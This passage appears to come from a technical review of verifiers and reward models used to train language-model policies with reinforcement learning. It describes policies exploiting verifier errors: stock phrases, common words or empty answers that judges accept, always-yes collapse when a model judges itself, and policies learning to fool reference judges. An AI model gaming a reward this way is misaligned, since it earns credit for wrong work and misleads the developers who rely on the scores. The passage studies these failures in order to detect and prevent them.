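Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the rate of a verifier error matters less than the policy's ability to discover the error and keep triggering it. The clearest support comes from Egashira and colleagues, who found that Qwen's accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the verifier accepted a random half of wrong responses, but fell to almost zero when it accepted wrong responses containing one common word. In another study in the survey, researchers added eight biases to a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

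The verifier's error rate still matters. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier made more errors before training and led to much more exploitation. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, random noise did about as much damage as an exploitable error. When the verifier misread each of ten features with a probability of 15%, the final true reward was 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, compared with 0.667 and 0.639 for the verifier that ignored extra features. But this noise was severe, affecting about 80% of responses.

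Reproducibility also separates harmful cases from harmless ones less cleanly than the survey suggests. Gupta and Joshi classify answer keys made from a model's own mistakes as errors that the policy cannot exploit. But the policy in Zhu and Kang's experiments reproduced those answers easily, so on each problem the error met the survey's own definition of exploitable. Wrong programs that pass weak tests can be just as easy to reproduce.

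A more useful distinction may be whether one trigger works across many problems. Wrong answer keys and weak unit tests reward a different mistake on each problem, so learning one mistake may bring little reward elsewhere. An empty answer or a stock phrase that a verifier always accepts earns reward on every problem, and reinforcing it on one problem makes it more likely on all the others. This would explain why some errors spread through a policy within a few hundred steps while others stay at their original level, but none of these studies varied how many problems a trigger worked on while keeping its initial frequency and advantage fixed. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

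## Measuring and retraining a verifier as the policy changes

A developer with several candidate verifiers would like to know, before a full training run, which one will produce the best policy. Robotics has the same problem. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed roughly 150 works on robot verifiers and found three tests in use: agreement with human labels, the performance of the policy that the verifier trains, and behaviour under reward hacking. Training a policy is the most direct test, but it requires one run per verifier. Tests that require less than a full run are useful to the extent that they predict its result.

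### Accuracy and spread

Accuracy on a fixed test set is the easiest thing to measure, but it depends heavily on how the examples were chosen. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes two test sets for verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer. The first has one correct and one incorrect response to each of 1,000 questions. The second has 1,000 responses on which five strong language models split three to two. Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% on the first set and 71.8% on the second, where a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The rule-based package math-verify scored 67.0% and 76.0%, so it was worse than Qwen3-32B on the first set but better on the second. Selection explains part of this reversal, because Qwen3-32B was one of the five models used to choose the second set. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, math-verify agreed with the true labels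 on only 10 of 168 examples, but the researchers had picked cases where it disagreed with a stronger judge.

Measuring accuracy on the current policy's responses avoids this problem, though the developer has to label new responses whenever the policy changes. Even this accuracy can be misleading. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies preference-based reward models, whose accuracy is the share of pairs they rank in the right order, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

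Suppose half the responses to a problem are correct. One verifier gives 0.51 to every correct response and 0.49 to every incorrect one. A second gives only 0 or 1 and is wrong on 10% of the correct responses and 10% of the incorrect ones. The first ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but its average scores for the two groups differ by only 0.02, compared with 0.8 for the second. A plain policy gradient therefore favours correct responses 40 times as strongly with the second verifier, even though it is less accurate.

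Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the scores among the policy's responses to one problem. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

$$V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is this variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training problems. In the example, $V$ is 0.0001 for the first verifier and 0.25 for the second, so the bound is about 14 times as long for the first. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than an almost completely inaccurate one. In their experiments, a learned reward model with more spread sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

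GRPO weakens this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. But the division also enlarges score differences unrelated to correctness. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

The spread of a verifier's scores depends on both the verifier and the policy. With verdicts of 0 or 1, the variance is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of the policy's responses that the verifier accepts. It is 0.25 if the verifier accepts half the responses and about 0.01 if it accepts one in a hundred. A large spread alone does not show that a verifier is good, since one that rewards a stock phrase also has a large spread when half the responses contain the phrase.

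### Does a more accurate verifier train a better policy?

In the comparison of judges mentioned earlier, Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with four language models as judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, the two that scored 61% and 81% on the first test set left the policy worse than it started, and the two that scored 92% and 95% improved it. None of the judges scored between 81% and 92%, so any threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

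The decline is surprising for a judge with 81% accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, so this judge had a $J$ of 0.62. If its errors were random, they should only slow learning. Either the judge's errors followed a pattern that the policy could learn, or the judge was less accurate on the policy's responses than on the benchmark's.

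Making a verifier highly accurate can improve the policy very little. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned verifiers on 43,000 examples from 15 language models, labelled by GPT-4o, with humans checking the harder cases. These verifiers were more than 95% accurate, even on question sets left out of the training data. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that policies rewarded by xVerify scored only 0.8 points higher than those rewarded by math-verify, a far less accurate classifier. They suggest this is likely because policies trained with math-verify learned to put their answers in the box that the package looks for, which would remove many of the false negatives that a fixed test set counts.

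Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, found a larger effect of verifier quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points", with a reward equal to the share of requirements that a verifier judged to be met. A program can check these requirements exactly, so it served as an oracle. Before training, the model scored 73.9% on a benchmark of such instructions. After 200 steps, it scored 73.8% with a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier, 82.4% with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, 84.0% with the 120-billion-parameter version and 87.2% with the exact program. A test before training would have ranked the two GPT-OSS verifiers in the wrong order, because on the initial policy's responses the smaller one had a $J$ of 0.59 per requirement and the larger one 0.57.

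The broadest comparison comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They screened 52 language models as verifiers and used 12 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. The verifier marked each answer against a list of weighted criteria. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as references and graded the trained policies. The researchers also measured how well each verifier agreed with the references on separate tasks, using the F1 score, which is high only if a verifier accepts most of what the reference accepts and little else.

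Agreement with the references identified a very weak verifier but did not predict which of the others would train better policies. On hard medical tasks, the verifier with an F1 of 0.54 trained poor policies. Two Gemma models, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, both brought the largest policy to a score of 0.34. Qwen3-8B also had an F1 of about 0.76, but when it judged a policy that started as the same model, the policy scored lower than it had before training. On the wider set of medical tasks, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37, while Grok's scored 0.46.

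Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with the smaller Gemma model and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because Gemma's price per token is lower. Averaged over all tasks and references, policies trained with this Gemma model scored one point below those trained with the best verifier tested, but Plesner and colleagues chose it after seeing the training results. A developer could decide before training to use the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy, but policies trained this way scored 2.7 points below the best on average. On the wider medical set, the gap was 6.2 points, and training achieved less than half of the available improvement.

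These results also depend on using models as references. If a verifier and a reference share a mistake, a policy that learns to exploit it gets a high score from both. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to fool the reference judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 of Claude's verdicts. Neither found an error, but that is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, and the experts did not look for errors that grow as a policy trains. Because Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with one of the expensive references, their study cannot show that the cheap verifiers match them.

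### Why error rates move

A fixed verifier's error rates can change a great deal as the policy's mistakes change. Suppose the verifier accepts 1% of responses with an arithmetic slip and 40% of those with a gap in the argument. If 90% of the base policy's wrong responses contain slips and 10% contain gaps, the false positive rate is 4.9%. Training may remove most of the slips first. Once gaps account for 80% of the remaining mistakes, the rate is 32.2%.

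Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that a verifier's false positive rate can depend on which language model wrote the responses. They had 15 models judge one another's responses without reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the incorrect responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to notice, while stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

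Wrong answer keys may account for part of the fall. Suppose 1.7% of the keys are wrong, as Cobbe and colleagues estimated for GSM8K. If a policy solves half the problems, fewer than 2% of its responses marked incorrect are really correct, but if it solves 97%, about 35% are. When a good verifier accepts these responses, they are counted as false positives. The measurement in *Variation in Verification* is especially prone to this error because it used only problems on which every model had at least one response marked incorrect, a condition that a problem with a wrong key almost always meets.

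False negatives depend more on the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers in the same study rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A verifier without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares results, so when it gets the problem wrong, it rejects correct responses. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. As a policy learns to solve harder problems, more of its correct responses are to problems where the verifier is least reliable. Huang and colleagues found that false negatives from rule-based verifiers also hold training back more as the policy gets stronger.

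Different models are an imperfect substitute for one policy at different stages of training. There is direct evidence for a simpler kind of verifier, which treats the policy's most common answer as correct. In one run Gupta and Joshi describe, the rewards' accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

A falling score on fresh responses does not prove that a verifier has become worse. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, where success required both the right format and the right answer, Cieślak and Łubiński measured the chance that the format check scores a successful response higher than a failed one. If $q$ is the share of failed responses that already have the right format, this chance is

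$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{format}} + q\,A_{\text{answer}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{format}}$ compares successes with format failures, and $A_{\text{answer}}$ compares them with responses that have the right format but the wrong answer. Before training, $q$ was 0.16, $A_{\text{format}}$ was 0.997 and $A_{\text{answer}}$ was 0.507, for a total of 0.92. After training, $A_{\text{format}}$ was still 0.995, but $q$ had risen to 0.96 and the total had fallen to 0.51. Even a flawless format check would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52.

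### How many fresh labels a measurement takes

Following these changes takes new labels, and low error rates are expensive to measure. Suppose the true false positive rate is 1% and the developer wants to know it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of incorrect responses to examine is about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}520.$$

Only incorrect responses count towards the estimate of the false positive rate. If the policy is right 60% of the time, the developer has to label about 3,800 responses to find 1,520 incorrect ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the developer has to label about 30,400. The developer therefore needs more labels as the policy improves, which is also when the false positive rate is likely to have changed.

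Labelling only accepted responses can save many labels on hard problems. Suppose a policy succeeds 1% of the time, and out of 1,000 responses a verifier with a 10% false negative rate accepts 9 correct ones and about 10 incorrect ones. The developer already knows the acceptance rate from the verifier's verdicts, so only has to estimate the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which takes about 15 labels for the same relative precision. If the policy is right 60% of the time, the same approach takes about 2,100 labels, plus labels on some rejected responses to estimate how often the policy is wrong. It saves little when the policy is right 95% of the time.

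The number of labels needed depends on what the developer wants to know. If the verifier accepts none of 299 independent incorrect responses, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 incorrect responses at each of the two measurements.

All these figures assume independent errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain some of it. With that correlation, the formula for correlated labels implies that a developer who labels eight incorrect responses per problem needs 4.7 times as many in total, or about 7,200 instead of 1,520. The corrections for known error rates described earlier depend on estimates of those rates, so they require the same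 labelling.

### Retraining on current responses

The most direct fix is to sample responses from the current policy, label them and train the verifier further on them. *V-STaR* does this in rounds. Each round requires new labels and another training run, and the new data may lack mistakes that the verifier must still recognise.

Cieślak and Łubiński describe two ways such retraining can do harm. Training the format check on labels for overall success makes it mediocre at judging answers and worse at judging format. If it is instead trained on correct format labels after the policy has stopped making format mistakes, the data contain almost no examples of what to reject. They demonstrate the first problem with comments labelled for emotions, where success means that a comment shows neither annoyance nor gratitude. A score for annoyance alone ranked comments correctly by annoyance 68% of the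 time but reached only 0.44 on overall success. A score that mixed both emotions fell to 57% on annoyance but rose to 0.68 on overall success, so a developer looking only at the overall figure would replace the better annoyance detector with the worse one.

In experiments with heart-signal data, retraining the component on overall success made it worse on responses from outside the current policy in every paired comparison. Keeping examples of the component's failures in the training data prevented this. Doing so requires some storage and a separate test for each component, but these take few resources compared with labelling.

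### Adding discovered false positives

A developer can also search for the verifier's false positives instead of waiting for the policy to find them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, searches the text a judge is likely to produce for short strings that turn a rejection into an acceptance. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to reject wrong responses containing those strings, by training a small set of added parameters.

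Over ten GRPO runs, the repair cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the original average. Eight runs across two datasets collapsed because of false positives without the repair, and none did with it. But a new search against the repaired judges found other strings that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the developer has to repeat the search. The evidence also comes from only one pairing of policy and judge.

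Another fix in the survey is to train a judge on truncated responses labelled incorrect. This training reduced the false positive rate for known trigger phrases to 0.1%, but nobody has tested it during reinforcement learning.

### Training verifier and policy together

If one model serves as both policy and verifier, every update to the policy also changes the verifier. This saves the memory and computation for a second model, and it can work without a stronger judge. It also gives training a second way to raise the reward. Write $v_\theta(y)$ for the score and $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the policy, both with the same parameters $\theta$ and with the problem left out of the notation. The gradient of the average score is

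$$\mathbb{E}\left[v_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta v_\theta(y)\right].$$

The first term makes highly scored responses more probable. The second raises the scores of responses the policy already gives, whether they are right or wrong. The second term is zero when the verifier is separate and fixed.

Dash and colleagues observed the result in the instruction-following model. When it trained on its own verdicts without a safeguard, its benchmark score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward rose. They call this *always-yes collapse* because the verifier ends up accepting nearly every response.

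They added several safeguards. The model judges each requirement several times, and the share of "yes" verdicts decides the outcome. It also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. It labels a response as meeting a requirement if at least 75% of its verdicts were "yes", and as failing it if at most 37.5% were. A penalty also lowers the rate of "yes" verdicts on responses that failed at least one requirement. The table shows the benchmark score after 100 steps.

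| Safeguards | Score |
|---|---|
| *Before training* | 73.9% |
| Known labels, three verdicts, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Known labels, three verdicts, weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| The same, with recent responses added | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight verdicts | 77.0% |

The full method gained about three points, while using a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier gained none. Training with a separate 20-billion-parameter verifier gained 8.5 points, though over 200 steps. Joint training is therefore mainly useful when no better verifier is available. It also needs labelled examples and up to eight verdicts for every requirement.

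Sharing parameters between the policy and the verifier is less risky when the labels come from outside the model. In *Trust, But Verify* (2025), a model learns to solve problems and to score its own solutions in the same run, with 1,024 problems and 128 verification examples per batch. Its score for a solution counts as correct only if it matches the score from a separate answer checker. A model that accepted every solution would therefore lose reward on the wrong ones.

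### Alternating between prover and verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* keeps the verifier fixed while training the model that writes proofs, then uses the new proofs to improve the verifier. Human marking became a bottleneck as the proofs got better, so the developers used extra computation to label them. The verifier examines each proof many times, and further passes check whether the faults it reports are real. A proof receives the lowest mark in any report if enough reports with that mark survive the check. It receives full marks if no reported fault survives, and the remaining proofs are discarded or go to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

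Repeating the verification helps if the verifier sometimes detects a fault that it usually misses. A verifier that detects a fault 20% of the time has a 97% chance of detecting it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and the resulting label can help train the next verifier to detect it more reliably. If the verifier never detects the fault, the proof gets full marks and the next verifier learns the same mistake. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, using a large amount of computation per problem. This score doesn't show how much the alternation contributed.

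### A rule first, then a small model

When a reference answer exists, one way to correct a rule's mistaken rejections is to have a language model recheck only the answers the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV*, described earlier, gains 2.6 to 2.8 points this way and adds 6% to training time. Huang and colleagues tested a similar combination, which gained 2.3 points and added 25.7% to training time.

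The combination accepts a response if either part accepts it, so its error rates are

$$\mathrm{FNR} = \mathrm{FNR}_{\text{rule}} \times \mathrm{FNR}_{\text{model}}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{rule}} + (1-\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{rule}})\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{model}},$$

where the model's rates apply to the responses that the rule rejected. Suppose the rule rejects 14% of correct responses and never accepts a wrong one, while the model recovers 62% of the wrongly rejected responses and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The false negative rate falls from 14% to 5.3%, and $J$ rises from 0.86 to 0.93. But on a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, 16% of accepted responses are now wrong, where before there were none.

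Adding the model to the rule is worthwhile if the model's false positives are random, but if they share a trigger, the policy can exploit it to earn reward for wrong answers that the rule alone would have rejected. This happened with the fine-tuned verifier of Huang and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* does not report its small model's false positive rate, which a developer would need here.

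### Several verifiers

Combining verifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Taking the lowest of several scores, the approximation to pessimism mentioned earlier, makes false positives rarer but rejects more correct responses. A majority vote is less strict.

However, language models make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together carried only about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula for correlated labels, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44 between their errors. In that study, better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In another study, a method that allows for shared causes of error beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two known trigger phrases. Neither study used the combined judge to train a policy, so it is unclear whether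 a policy would find the mistakes that all the judges share.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, select one verifier at a time from a pool instead of combining verdicts. The method accepts responses that score above the verifier's upper threshold, rejects those below its lower threshold and sends the rest to an oracle. It also sends the oracle a small random share of accepted and rejected responses, because it could not otherwise detect wrong acceptances.

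When the oracle finds a response incorrect, the upper threshold rises by an amount proportional to $1-\alpha$ if the verifier's score was above the threshold, and falls by an amount proportional to $\alpha$ otherwise, where $\alpha$ is the target false positive rate. These movements balance when the share of incorrect responses above the threshold is $\alpha$. If a response had a 5% chance of being randomly checked, the adjustment is multiplied by 20 to account for the responses that weren't checked. The lower threshold controls false negatives in the same way.

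Hajihashemi and Shen prove that this controls both error rates over the whole stream of responses, even if the mix of problems changes. They do not train a policy on the verdicts. During training, a policy could learn to produce wrong responses that get the highest possible score. Moving the threshold cannot correct the order of the scores, so the threshold would have to rise until almost every response went to the oracle.

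### Certificates that expire

A measured error rate can be low by luck, and a *finite-sample certificate* adds a margin to account for this. Hu and colleagues use one in their update-checking method, described earlier, to certify that at most a share $\rho$ of the updates they use point in the wrong direction. They fix a list $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate selection rules in advance and run each on $n$ records before looking at the true labels. Each wrong update that the rule used then scores $1-\rho$, each right one $-\rho$, and each unused one 0. The average score is negative exactly when the share of wrong updates among those used is below $\rho$.

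A rule passes only if its average stays at or below zero after adding

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(3|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the certificate is wrong. It must also use enough updates and stay within the budget for consulting a second verifier. If no rule passes, the method makes no updates at all.

In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, 7.0% of the updates used were wrong, against a target of 8%. Verification cost 16% more than with one verifier, and the policy reached 74.1% accuracy. Across several kinds of verifier error, the certified limits held in 57 of 60 runs.

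Certifying a rule takes many labels when the margin is small. If the method used 41% of the updates in the certification records, as it did in that experiment, and 7.0% of those were wrong, the average would be about 0.004 below zero. Certifying even a single rule with that margin at 95% confidence would take about 113,000 records. Using an inequality that accounts for how rarely wrong updates occur would cut that to roughly a tenth.

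The certificate applies to the policy and verifier that produced the records, so Hu and colleagues require a new one with fresh labels whenever either changes. If a developer renews it 20 times and divides a total risk of 5% equally among the certificates, each needs 1.7 times as many labels as a single certificate would, and the whole run needs about 35 times as many. The certificate does not cover responses from later versions of the policy trained between renewals.
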